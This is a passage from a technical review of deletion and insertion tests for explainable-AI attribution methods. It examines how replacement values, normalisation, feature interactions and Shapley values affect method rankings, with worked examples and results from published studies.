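The deletion score is better for the ranking that puts a first when the replacement is (0, 0), but for the ranking that puts b first when it is (2, −2). In any linear model with weights w, replacing xᵢ with vᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − vᵢ). The neutrality condition fixes only the sum of the wᵢvᵢ, so the individual drops can still vary. This model has no interactions and does not behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs, so the replacement alone changes which ranking scores better. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reports the same problem for attributions, which can differ greatly between reference inputs that are all neutral for the network.

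The formula also explains a bias of constant fills. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) notes that attributions relative to a constant may overrate features whose values are far from that constant and underrate features whose values are close to it, even important ones.

### The flamingo experiment

Brunke and colleagues looked for such reversals in an ordinary trained network. They took a ResNet-50 and photographs from the ImageNet validation set, and compared a RISE map with a Grad-CAM map of the same photograph. They removed one pixel at a time until all 50,176 were gone, in MoRF and in LeRF order. Their MoRF score is the area over the curve and their LeRF score the area under it, so higher is better for both. They considered five replacements:

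- black
- mid-grey, with a pixel value of 127
- white
- the colour that the network's preprocessing turns into zeros, which is the mean colour of the training data
- a copy of the photograph blurred with a standard deviation of 10 pixels

Earlier papers had used weaker blurs of 3 or 5 pixels, but these can leave the output for the class well above zero.

With the same network, the same photograph of a flamingo and the same two maps, RISE had the better MoRF score with the blurred replacement, and Grad-CAM had the better one with the zero-after-preprocessing colour. Grad-CAM also had the better LeRF score with the blurred replacement, so the two orders of removal ranked the methods differently even though the replacement was the same. The paper shows MoRF results only for these two replacements, which Petsiuk and colleagues had used for their insertion and deletion scores, and reports that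 the others lead to the same conclusion.

RISE fills hidden regions with the zero-after-preprocessing colour, yet on the flamingo it lost when the test used that colour and won when the test used the blur. The fill RISE uses also affects what it highlights. When Brunke and colleagues changed that fill, the highlighted part of one bird moved from its left wing to its feet.

With a fixed replacement value, the winner also varied between photographs. Grad-CAM won on a chimpanzee and RISE on a beacon. This is weaker evidence against the test, because each map may really have been better for the photograph it won on.

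Brunke and colleagues also object to averaging unnormalised areas. The largest possible area over the curve is smaller when the class probability starts at 0.4 than when it starts at 0.9, so photographs with low initial confidence count for less in the average. Suppose map P achieves 80% of the possible area on a photograph that starts at 0.9 and 50% on one that starts at 0.4, while map Q achieves 70% on both. P then has the larger average area (0.46 against 0.455), although Q achieves the larger average share of the possible area (70% against 65%).

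RISE uses random masks, and Brunke and colleagues computed each map three times with independent sets of 32,768 masks, about four times as many as Petsiuk and colleagues used. The three maps were close to one another for only 389 of 1,000 random photographs. They differed for a photograph of several goldfish, probably because masks covering half the image nearly always left at least one fish visible, so the class score stayed high whichever parts were hidden. These maps converged when the masks left about a tenth of the image visible. The count of 389 depends on the cutoff for closeness, which Brunke and colleagues set at the peak of the observed distances and then checked by eye. Still, if a map changes between runs, part of the difference between its deletion score and another method's may be sampling noise.

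The reversals come from selected photographs. Brunke and colleagues do not report how often the winner changes, or whether it changes when results are averaged over a whole data set, as in most comparisons. They vary the replacement value, but all their MoRF and LeRF tests are cumulative. They do not repeat the comparison with single deletion, so they do not isolate the effects of accumulation or interactions. The flamingo example shows that the replacement value can decide a comparison. It does not show that step-by-step removal causes the reversal, and it is not enough to support the paper's conclusion that current perturbation methods should not be used in practice.

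### Forty ways to run the same test

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, looked at averages, using 100 random ImageNet photographs. They combined four patch counts (from 25 to 5,000 per image), two differently trained versions of ResNet-50 and five replacements:

- the mean colour of the data set
- a colour drawn from the same photograph
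- content from a random training photograph
- simple inpainting, which continues the surrounding pixels into the gap
- inpainting by a diffusion model, which generates realistic content to fit the rest

Five attribution methods and random order were ranked in these 40 set-ups. MoRF produced 17 different rankings and LeRF produced 23. In one comparison of three methods, Integrated Gradients came first in MoRF and last in LeRF when the fill came from training photographs. These positions were reversed with the diffusion fill. Someone who wanted to promote a method could report the set-up in which it did best.

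Blücher and colleagues propose a reference out-of-model-scope score (R-OMS) to organise these results. The score is the model's probability for the original class after random patches have been replaced. Its average over all shares of removed patches equals the area under the curve of the random-ranking control, so a tester who has run that control already has it. A high score means that the model still recognises the photograph from the remaining patches. Random order beat established attribution methods where the score was low, and the MoRF rankings agreed with one another where it was high. The correlation between the score and agreement with the most common ranking was 0.79 for MoRF and 0.45 for LeRF.

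How neutral a fill is also depends on how the model was trained. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, but one was trained with much heavier data augmentation. It still recognised photographs with many mean-coloured patches, while the standard version soon failed to. Filling patches with content from other training photographs lowered the score steeply even though the content was realistic, probably because it contradicted the rest of the image.

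Blücher and colleagues also explain part of the disagreement between MoRF and LeRF. Let R be the area under the random-order curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. A MoRF ranking can beat random order by at most R, because its area cannot fall below zero. A LeRF ranking can beat random order by at most 1 − R. If a harsh fill lowers R to 0.2, even a perfect MoRF ranking can beat random order by only 0.2, so all methods score close together. In the experiments, the spread between methods rose with R for MoRF (correlation 0.88) and fell with R for LeRF (−0.92).

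The proposed remedy, the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), is the LeRF area minus the MoRF area. Subtracting the areas cancels damage that depends only on the number of replacements, as does subtracting one attribution's score from another's. With SRG, the 40 set-ups produced 7 different rankings, which differed only among neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across set-ups was 0.0005 with SRG, compared with 0.0110 with MoRF and 0.0128 with LeRF.

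Blücher and colleagues also tested whether an attribution benefits from using the same fill as the test. Shapley values usually scored best when the two matched, but a mismatch lowered SRG by at most about 0.07. In the main comparison, Shapley values scored 0.47 with a matching fill and 0.40 with the worst mismatch, which was still higher than LRP's 0.35.

R-OMS is an imperfect measure of reliability because a high score can also mean that the replacement removed very little. Replacing pixels with their original values would give the best possible score, and every deletion curve would be flat.

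### Removing information or keeping the image familiar

Picard and colleagues measured how much information 11 replacements removed, including noise, constant colours and shuffled pixels, and how familiar the altered images remained to the model. They measured removal by how far the model's class scores (before conversion to probabilities) fell as the replacement covered more of the image, and familiarity by the distance between the altered image and the nearest training image in the network's internal features. None of the existing replacements did well on both measures. Those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data. Deletion rankings of more than 15 attribution methods, calculated on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, varied strongly with the replacement.

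Picard and colleagues reject using a generative model to fill the removed region, even though the result looks realistic. Their example is a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A correct attribution ranks the snow first, so the tester removes it first. The generative model, given a dog in a snowy landscape, fills the snow back in. When the dog is removed too, the model may fill the gap with more snow. The class score stays high, so the test penalises a correct attribution.

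Blücher and colleagues, by contrast, consider diffusion the most reliable fill. It had the highest R-OMS in their comparison, and its effect on a vision transformer closely resembled that of dropping the patches. The two findings are compatible because inpainting keeps the image familiar but removes only what the surrounding pixels do not predict. A diffusion fill is therefore reasonable for an isolated detail but poor for snow, grass or anything else that continues beyond the removed region.

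Picard and colleagues also show that the favoured attribution method depends on the replacement even in a linear model. If features are replaced with zeros, the best deletion order sorts them by wᵢxᵢ. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, RISE and the gradient multiplied by the input all give this order. If the tester instead adds random noise to a feature, the expected change depends only on wᵢ, which is the value that the gradient map and SmoothGrad give. The published proposition about noise has a sign error, because adding noise between 0 and 1 raises the expected output by wᵢ/2. Removing the features with the largest weights first therefore gives the largest area instead of the smallest. The result holds if the tester subtracts the noise. A feature with value 10 and weight 1 should then be removed after one with value 1 and weight 5, but before it if the replacement is zero.

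On the ResNet-50, insertion rankings were much more stable than deletion rankings, but this does not make insertion more trustworthy. About 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from steps close to the original image. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion mainly rewards maps that quickly make the image resemble the training data again. Insertion rankings were also less stable on a vision transformer.

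Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, checked whether such tests rank a map of random numbers last, as they should. They compared it with 14 attribution methods and an edge detector on 15 combinations of data set and network. The random map came last in 2 of the 15 combinations for deletion with black, 11 for insertion into a black image and 12 for insertion into a blurred one. Its average deletion score (0.302, where lower is better) was slightly better than Grad-CAM's (0.310).

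Picard and colleagues propose tailoring the replacement to the model under test. They search for an image that makes every input to the network's last layer zero, so that only that layer's constant terms determine the output. This image offered a better compromise between removal and familiarity than the existing fills. They acknowledge that the search may not find the best solution. More importantly, a fully neutral image may still have pieces that are not neutral, as in the example of f = a + b. And because different models lead to very different images, comparing models would also mean comparing fills.

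They also repeated the SRG test with 10 replacements and 12 attribution methods, and the ranking still depended on the replacement. They think Blücher and colleagues found stable rankings because that study tested no replacements that remove a lot of information.

### Choosing settings to get a result

If several settings are defensible, a researcher can try them all and report the most convenient. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) did this deliberately in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. They combined three patch sizes, three replacements (two kinds of noise and a blur) and the option of normalising the attribution scores, all common in the literature. They then searched the 18 combinations for settings that favoured a chosen method over its competitors. The methods were LRP, gradient maps and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values.

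On MNIST digits, changing the fill from uniform noise to a blur was enough to move LRP from last place to first. On small chest X-rays from the PneumoniaMNIST data set, each of the three methods could be made the winner (lower scores are better):

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient map | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (common settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
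| Gradient map | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

The attack had less effect on 100 ImageNet photographs. The gradient map stayed first whichever method the search was set to favour, although its lead over Kernel SHAP shrank from 3.79 to 0.45. Other settings might still have put a different method first, because the search optimised the differences between scores and not the order of the methods.

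As a defence, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every allowed setting and averaging the ranks. Over all four data sets, LRP ranked slightly ahead of Kernel SHAP, and the gradient map came last. On ImageNet, the gradient map had the worst average rank even though it ranked first under all four settings for which the paper lists scores, so it must have done badly under others. Averaging makes it harder to get a favourable result by picking a single setting, but someone still chooses which settings and competing methods to include.

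*Learn to Rank* (2026) uses a simpler form of averaging, reporting each method's mean score over black, mean-coloured and blurred fills. Averaging scores instead of ranks gives the most influence to the fill that spreads the methods' scores furthest apart. Neither kind of average removes an artefact that all the fills share.

### What stayed the same in the breast MRI study

In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, a black fill nearly erased the gap between attributions and random order. The study also tested a white fill and the darkest value in each scan. The scans were standardised, so most values lay within a few units of zero, whereas the black fill was −10 and the white fill was 10. The numbers are areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

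| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The gap between random order and the best method was 0.077 with white, 0.153 with the darkest value, and 0.176 with attention masking. Choosing a value that occurs in the scan thus gave most of the separation that attention masking provides.

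Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement value, but their results support a more limited conclusion, that the replacement value mostly changed how clearly the test separated good methods from bad ones. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout (which combines attention weights and gradients across layers) swap first place, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap with every replacement value. Both also score better than the other methods with every replacement value, though by at most 0.012 with black.

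The choice of class had a larger effect on Grad-CAM, one of the leading methods. Grad-CAM normally explains one particular class, whereas raw attention weights are the same for all classes. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 for the class in question but 0.475 when Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all three classes. The attention weights of the last layer scored 0.407, which is worse than the ordinary Grad-CAM map but better than the averaged one.

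### Comparing scores across inputs and models

Area scores are even harder to compare between models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two linear models that both output 1 when their four features all equal 1. The first has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. If AOPC is the average drop over the four removals, the correct ranking scores 0.75 on the first model and 0.90 on the second. The scores differ only because the second model concentrates its weight on fewer features.

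Edin and colleagues rescale each score by the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal can achieve on the same model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The reverse of the correct ranking scores 0.50 on the first model and 0.35 on the second. An AOPC of 0.70 therefore becomes 0.80 on the first model and 0.64 on the second after normalisation. The limits also vary widely between real language models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for one and mediocre for the other. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compare unnormalised scores across models.

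On a single input and model, normalising cannot change the order of the attribution methods, because it subtracts and divides by the same numbers for every method. It can change averages over many inputs, and so addresses the objection about photographs with low initial confidence. In practice, normalising had little effect on comparisons between attribution methods. On five data sets of longer texts, the rank correlation between results before and after normalising was 0.81 to 0.99 when comparing methods and 0.25 to 1 when comparing models.

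Finding the limits is the slow step. Twelve words have 479 million possible orders, so for longer texts Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds up orders word by word and keeps only the most promising. With a small beam, this took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. One data set needed a beam 200 times as large.

Normalising does not correct for a bad replacement value, because the search for the best order uses the same value as the test. The search favours whichever order lowers the output most, even if the replacement value causes the drop. In the additive model that loses 5 points whenever c is removed but b is not, the "best" order therefore starts with c, the least important feature.

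### Different replacements as different questions

Some researchers do not regard this dependence as a defect. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) compares Integrated Gradients maps with different reference inputs and concludes that "neither picture is wrong". The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs for the input x and the reference x′, so they explain a different comparison for each reference. Suppose a weather forecast is f = a + b, with inputs (3, 2) today and (2, −2) yesterday. Scores of 1 and 4 correctly explain why the forecast rose from 0 to 5, while scores of 3 and 2 correctly explain how today's forecast differs from the forecast for (0, 0).

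*Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) goes further and calls the dependence on the baseline beneficial. With a network that predicts global mean temperature from annual maps, different baselines let climate researchers investigate different scientific questions.

The same reasoning applies to removal tests. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) includes the replacement in its definition of AOPC, where the score averages the model's output over fills drawn from a distribution q(· | x, S). Here S is the set of removed regions. Changing q defines a different score, so two choices of q can favour different attributions without contradicting each other.

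This defence works if the reference means something in the application and the tester chooses it before seeing the results. The attribution must also use the same reference as the test, because otherwise the two measure different things, and the model must give sensible outputs on the partly replaced inputs. Yesterday's weather can meet all these conditions, although a map that combines half of yesterday's weather with half of today's may be physically impossible.

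The defence fails when several fills are all meant to represent a missing feature. The blur and the mean colour were both used this way for the flamingo, so their opposite results for RISE and Grad-CAM do conflict. In the MRI study, the test with the black fill accurately measures how the classifier reacts to patches with a value of −10, but radiologists don't need that information. The flamingo is also a counterexample to the suggestion in *Carefully choose the baseline* that a single uninformative reference should be enough for classification because the classes fix the decision boundaries in advance. Both fills left the class probability near zero, yet they gave opposite results.

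The choice of replacement can also change what the test measures, which is easy to miss. To avoid unfamiliar images, Nieradzik and colleagues change every pixel by only one of 255 brightness steps, in the direction that should most reduce the class probability. They then restore the original pixels in the order of the ranking and measure how fast the probability recovers. The random map came last in all 15 combinations, and SmoothGrad and the plain gradient map took the first two places on all three data sets. But for such a small change, restoring a pixel raises the output roughly in proportion to the size of its gradient, so an order based on gradient size is close to optimal by construction. The test measures sensitivity to tiny changes, and a pixel with a small gradient can still belong to a region the model needs, for example when the model is already so confident that slight changes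 make no difference.

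## Why feature effects do not add up

A deletion test can mislead even when every altered input resembles the training data and the replacement values are appropriate. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on three yes-or-no features: whether they have a job (a), a guarantor (b) and a home (c). With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the score is f = ab + 0.6c, so a job and a guarantor add one point together but nothing separately. Suppose also that all eight combinations are common in the training data. Removing a feature changes a yes to a no and produces another ordinary applicant, so there is no distribution shift, and the replacement adds no edges or outlines. But for an applicant with all three features, removing the job lowers the score by 1 if the guarantor is still present and by 0 if the guarantor has already been removed.

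Each drop on a deletion curve is a marginal contribution, the difference one feature makes to the output when a particular set of other features is present. Let v(S) be the output when the features in S keep their original values and all others have their replacement values. If step k removes feature rₖ and leaves the set S, the drop at that step is v(S ∪ {rₖ}) − v(S). The drops add up to the total fall in output because each step begins where the previous one ended, but each drop is measured with a different S.

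With d features, each feature has 2ᵈ⁻¹ marginal contributions, one for every set of the other features. For a patch in an image of 196 patches, that is about 5 × 10⁵⁸. The curve contains only one of them. These contributions can differ unless the model is additive, in which case they are all equal and it doesn't matter which one the tester records.

A feature's position in the ranking therefore determines which of its effects the test measures. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) names the two extremes. The in-context effect is the change from replacing one feature in an otherwise intact input. Single deletion and the first step of a deletion curve both measure this effect. The standalone effect is the change from putting one original feature into an input made up entirely of replacement values. The last step of the curve measures this effect. The applicant's job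 has an in-context effect of 1 and a standalone effect of 0.

### Saturation, redundancy and complementarity

Saturation occurs when the output is so close to its limit that a little more or less evidence hardly changes it. Many classifiers add up evidence and convert the sum to a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Suppose three features each add 4 to a constant of −6. The output is σ(6) = 0.998 with all three, 0.881 with two, 0.119 with one and 0.002 with none. Each removal lowers the sum by exactly 4, but the output drops by about 0.12, then 0.76, then 0.12. Whichever feature the tester removes second therefore appears more than six times as important as each of the others.

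Two features are redundant when either one alone is enough for the model, as with the two goldfish patches. A simple example is max(a, b) with both features equal to 1, where removing one feature leaves the output unchanged and removing the other as well lowers it.

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, designed a way to create this situation in an image network. They start from an image of random noise, keep the network's weights fixed and optimise the pixels of two patches. The optimisation pushes the patches to activate a chosen class, and penalises any change in that output when one patch disappears while the other stays. Khakzar and colleagues would expect an attribution to credit the two patches equally, whereas single deletion credits neither. (They call this case "feature saturation", although it is redundancy in the sense used here.)

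One feature can also make another redundant without the reverse being true. In *Explanations of Black-Box Models Based on Directional Feature Interactions*, Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023) examined a network that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative, using the sentence "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful". "Worst" and "awful" each cancelled the other's influence on the prediction. "Worst" also cancelled the influence of "surprisingly", but not the reverse. Ordinary Shapley values showed only that all three words were influential. In a deletion test, "surprisingly" would probably seem unimportant if removed early and more important if removed after the other two words.

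Two features can be redundant in the data without being redundant in the model. Shamail and McWhite (2025), in *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, generated data in which the target equals X₁ and X₂ is a noisy copy of X₁³. The correlation between the features revealed the redundancy, but Shapley-based interaction values for the model did not. A model trained on such data can rely on X₁ alone, and its feature effects then add up exactly.

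Complementarity, or synergy, is the opposite of redundancy. The features have an effect only in combination, like the job and the guarantor. Shamail and McWhite added features to a model in random order and recorded how much each one reduced the error. When the target was the product of three features, the first two added hardly helped, whichever they were, and nearly all of the improvement came with the third. A deletion test goes through the same sets in reverse, so it attributes nearly all of the effect to whichever feature is removed first.

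| Model, with a = b = 1 | Drop at the first removal | Drop at the second removal |
|---|---|---|
| a + b (additive) | 1 | 1 |
| max(a, b) (redundant) | 0 | 1 |
| ab (complementary) | 1 | 0 |

The order of removal can even determine whether removing a feature raises or lowers the output. Oh's test functions include f = 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂. With x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.9 and zeros as replacements, removing x₁ first raises the output from −0.7 to 0. Removing x₂ first raises the output to 2, and removing x₁ then lowers it to 0.

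### Two correct rankings that lose to a third

In the lender's model, the output falls from 1.6 to 0 as the three features go from 1 to 0. The home (c) always adds 0.6. The job adds 1 if the guarantor is present and 0 otherwise. In half of all deletion orders, the guarantor is still present when the job is deleted, so the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 for a, b and c. Deleting each feature on its own lowers the output by 1, 1 and 0.6, so c ranks first by Shapley value but last by single-deletion effect. Swapping a and b makes no difference, so there are only three distinct deletion orders to consider.

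| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, a, b (Shapley values) | 1.6, 1, 0, 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| a, b, c (single deletion) | 1.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| a, c, b (neither) | 1.6, 0.6, 0, 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Both attributions are exactly correct by their own definitions, but a ranking that follows from neither is better at lowering the output quickly. Once a is removed, b contributes nothing, so the output falls fastest if c is removed next and b last.

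The average deletion area over all six orders is 1.73, so a random-ranking control would lead the tester to conclude that both attributions are worse than chance. Features a and b play identical roles, but any attribution that scores them equally places them next to each other in the ranking, which gives an area of 1.8 or 2.0, worse than the average either way. Only a ranking that separates them can beat the average, and that ranking comes last in the insertion test, even though the replacement values are the same.

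If the model is instead f = max(a, b) + 0.6c, the Shapley values are still 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, but the deletion areas become 2.8 for c, a, b; 3.0 for a, b, c; and 3.4 for a, c, b. The Shapley order now has the smallest area, and the order that was best for the first model has the largest. The two models have the same Shapley values but different best deletion orders, so Shapley values alone don't determine the best order.

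The redundant model also shows that Shapley values depend on how the input is divided into features. If a single feature b carried the information, as in b + 0.6c, it would have a Shapley value of 1 and rank above c. When two copies carry it, each gets 0.5 and ranks below c. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) derives this effect for an exact duplicate in the data, which can also change the other features' values even though the model's predictions on real data stay the same. Neighbouring pixels are rarely exact duplicates, but they share enough information for patch size to matter.

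One ranking can be best at every step only if the best sets are nested. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) states this condition for insertion: the best set of n features to keep must lie inside the best set of n + 1, for every n. When the condition holds, the ranking with the best area under the insertion curve also gives the best set of every size. Additive models always satisfy it, but the lender's model does not. Its best single feature to keep is c (output 0.6) and its best pair is a and b (output 1), so no ranking can be best at both steps.

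### The area in terms of main effects and interactions

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, derived a formula for how interactions enter the area. They start with an anchored decomposition, which splits the model's response into separate and joint effects, all measured from the particular input x. (A more common decomposition, the analysis of variance, measures them from averages over a distribution of inputs.) For each set of features u, they define

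Δᵤ = Σ (−1)^(|u| − |v|) f(x with the features in v replaced), summed over all subsets v of u.

For a single feature, Δ is the change in output from replacing it alone. For a pair, it is the change from replacing both minus the two separate changes. For the empty set, it is f(x). In the lender's model, Δ is 1.6 for the empty set, −1 for a, −1 for b, −0.6 for c, +1 for the pair a and b, and zero for every other set. The pair's +1 corrects for double counting, because the separate effects of a and b both include the loss of the same point.

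If the tester replaces the n features one by one, the sum of the n + 1 outputs along the curve is

Σ (n − ⌈u⌉ + 1) Δᵤ, summed over all sets u,

where ⌈u⌉ is the step at which the last member of u is replaced. An interaction has no effect on the curve until that step, and then it affects every later point. For the order a, c, b, the sum is 4(1.6) − 3(1) − 2(0.6) − 1(1) + 1(1) = 2.2. Subtracting half of the first and last outputs, which is 0.8 for every order, gives the area of 1.4 in the table.

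The formula shows what a deletion score rewards besides large separate effects. Complementary features have a positive pair term, which raises the area once the second member is removed, so the best orders remove one member late. Redundant features have a negative pair term, which lowers the area once both copies are removed, so the best orders tend to remove the whole group early. Neither preference depends on whether one member of the group is more important than the other.

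Hama and colleagues also calculate the expected area for a random order. On average, the last member of a set of |u| features goes at step |u|(n + 1)/(|u| + 1), which for three features is step 2 for a single feature and step 2⅔ for a pair. Compared with the area under a straight line between the first and last outputs, the expected area differs by

(n + 1)/2 · Σ [(1 − |u|)/(1 + |u|)] Δᵤ, summed over all non-empty sets u.

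Single features drop out because their factor is zero, so in an additive model, perturbing features in random order gives, on average, exactly the area under the straight line. For the lender's model, that area is 2.4, and the pair term subtracts 0.67, giving 1.73. In the redundant version, the pair term adds 0.67, giving 3.07.

A low random-order area can mean that the model needs several features together, which complicates using the area as a measure of damage. Blücher and colleagues treat a low area as a sign that the replacement has pushed the input outside what the model can handle. The complementary and redundant models receive the same ordinary applicants, yet the area is 0.36 of its maximum for the complementary model and 0.64 for the redundant one.

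### When the Shapley order is best

Interactions do not always disrupt the ranking. Hama and colleagues prove that sorting by Shapley value gives the best area whenever the model is a strictly increasing function of an additive one. Logistic regression is such a model because it applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum. Its probabilities have interactions of every order, but these come from the sigmoid's curvature, not from any special relation between features.

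The proof swaps neighbouring features in the removal order. Each swap changes only one point on the curve, where one of the two features has been removed and the other remains. Removing the feature with the larger contribution to the sum first makes the sum at that point lower, and because the function is increasing, its output is lower too. Repeated swaps therefore improve any order until the contributions are sorted from largest to smallest. Shapley values give the same order, because adding the larger contributor to any set of other features gives a higher output than adding the smaller one. Integrated Gradients also gives this order if the function is differentiable.

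For example, suppose the contributions to the sigmoid are 5, 4 and 3 instead of three 4s. Removing the features in the correct order lowers the output by 0.27, 0.68 and 0.04, so the second feature seems far more important than the first. But the area under the curve is still lowest for the correct order, at 1.28, compared with 1.43 if the first two features are swapped and 1.72 for the reverse order. Saturation therefore makes the individual drops misleading, but rankings can still be compared correctly. The function max(a, b) can't be rescaled into a sum in this way. If removing either copy leaves the output unchanged, each must contribute zero to the hidden sum, which would wrongly imply that removing both also leaves the output unchanged.

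Hama and colleagues use a three-feature counterexample to show that ordering features by Shapley value does not always give the best score in an insertion test, where a higher sum of outputs is better. Separately, the features change the output by 3, 2 and 1, and the first two have an interaction of A. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally, so the values are 3 + A/2, 2 + A/2 and 1. If A is −1.5, they are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting the features in this order scores 11, but moving the third ahead of the second gives 11.5. No such counterexample exists with only two features, because the feature with the larger separate effect has the larger Shapley value and also gives the higher score when inserted first.

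### House prices and electron collisions

Hama and colleagues then compared six attribution methods on two neural networks trained on tables of data. One predicts house prices in Bangalore from 38 features, 36 of them binary. The other predicts invariant mass from 16 measurements of electron collisions at CERN.

Their tests start with one real data point, rather than a blank input, and change its features one by one into those of another. For each house, they took the 20 nearest houses that differed from it in at least 12 features and chose the one whose predicted price differed most. They used a similar rule for the collisions. The insertion test begins with the features expected to raise the output most, and the deletion test begins with those expected to lower it most. The score is the area between the curve and the straight line joining its ends, with the sign set so that higher is better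 in both tests.

| Ranking | Houses, insertion | Houses, deletion | Collisions, insertion | Collisions, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP (Shapley values) | 0.628 | 0.423 | 18.5 | 16.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.572 | 0.422 | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.548 | 0.425 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| LIME | 0.499 | 0.395 | 17.3 | 15.8 |
| Gradient × input | 0.206 | 0.185 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Gradient | −0.093 | −0.098 | −1.3 | 0.2 |
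| Random order | −0.020 | −0.023 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

DeepLIFT passes the difference between an input and a reference input back through the network layer by layer. The unit is ten million rupees for houses and the gigaelectronvolt (GeV) for collisions, in both cases multiplied by the number of features changed.

The Shapley order came first in three of the four columns and nearly tied for first in the fourth, even though nothing guarantees this for a neural network. The two methods based on simple gradients did badly, probably because they don't use the second data point and so can't account for the direction in which each feature will change. Hama and colleagues did not compute the best possible order, so the results don't show how close the Shapley order came to it.

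In these comparisons, random order scored close to zero, as it would in an additive model. When Hama and colleagues instead paired the collisions at random, which put the two points further apart, random order scored 3.8 for insertion and −3.8 for deletion. The two scores sum to zero, as the theory predicts for any model, but their distance from zero indicates substantial interactions. For the Shapley order, the correlation between the insertion and deletion scores fell from 0.82 to −0.28, so an explanation that did well in one test now tended to do slightly worse in the other.

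Some of these interactions may be the model's responses to impossible inputs. Several of the 16 measurements are calculated from others, so a mixture of two collisions usually violates the laws of physics. On one pair, the insertion score exceeded 150, although every real collision in the data has a mass between 2 and 110 GeV. Hama and colleagues trace this score to an extreme response to an artificial mixture. The anchored decomposition describes the model's outputs on the mixed inputs, so it cannot separate the rules the model learned from its behaviour far from the data. The lender example avoids this problem only because all eight combinations are realistic.

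### Sensitivity-n

In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) considered the sizes of the scores instead of their order. An attribution satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, the scores add up to the fall in output when all n are removed together. Sensitivity-1 requires each score to equal the fall in output when that feature alone is removed. When n is the total number of features, the scores must add up to the total fall in output from the input to its fully replaced version, a property called completeness.

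In the lender's model, these two requirements contradict each other. Sensitivity-1 requires scores of 1, 1 and 0.6, which sum to 2.6, whereas the total fall is 1.6. The Shapley values sum to 1.6, but the job's value is half the effect of removing the job alone.

Ancona and colleagues studied five methods: Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, one version of LRP, the gradient multiplied by the input, and occlusion (which uses the single-deletion effects as scores). They proved that these methods all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, in which case all five give identical scores. Intuitively, an attribution has only one number per feature, which is too few to describe how the features combine, because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of features.

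The published proof assumes that every non-linear model has a pair of features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The model max(a, b, c), with all three equal to 1, is an exception, because removing any one or two features changes nothing. Scores of zero then satisfy Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2 but fail Sensitivity-3, so the conclusion still holds for this model. Occlusion alone also does not require a linear model. It satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n on a² + b², for example, because the two features' effects add up even though each one is curved.

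Ancona and colleagues tested how far real networks depart from this ideal. They drew 100 random sets of features of each size from an input, correlated the sum of the scores in each set with the change in output, and averaged the results over about a thousand inputs. In every experiment, the correlation for occlusion was 1 for single features and fell steadily as the sets grew. For large sets, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had higher correlations than occlusion.

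The same difference appeared in a deletion curve for a handwritten zero. Removing pixels in the order given by occlusion changed the output faster at first, but Integrated Gradients overtook it after about 20 pixels. Ancona and colleagues suggest that the empty centre of the digit contains many pixels that matter little individually but a lot together. A tester who stopped after 10 pixels would prefer occlusion, while one who continued much further might prefer Integrated Gradients. However, the background pixels had a value of −1 and the replacement was 0, so "removing" the empty centre turned it grey, which may explain part of the later fall in the output.

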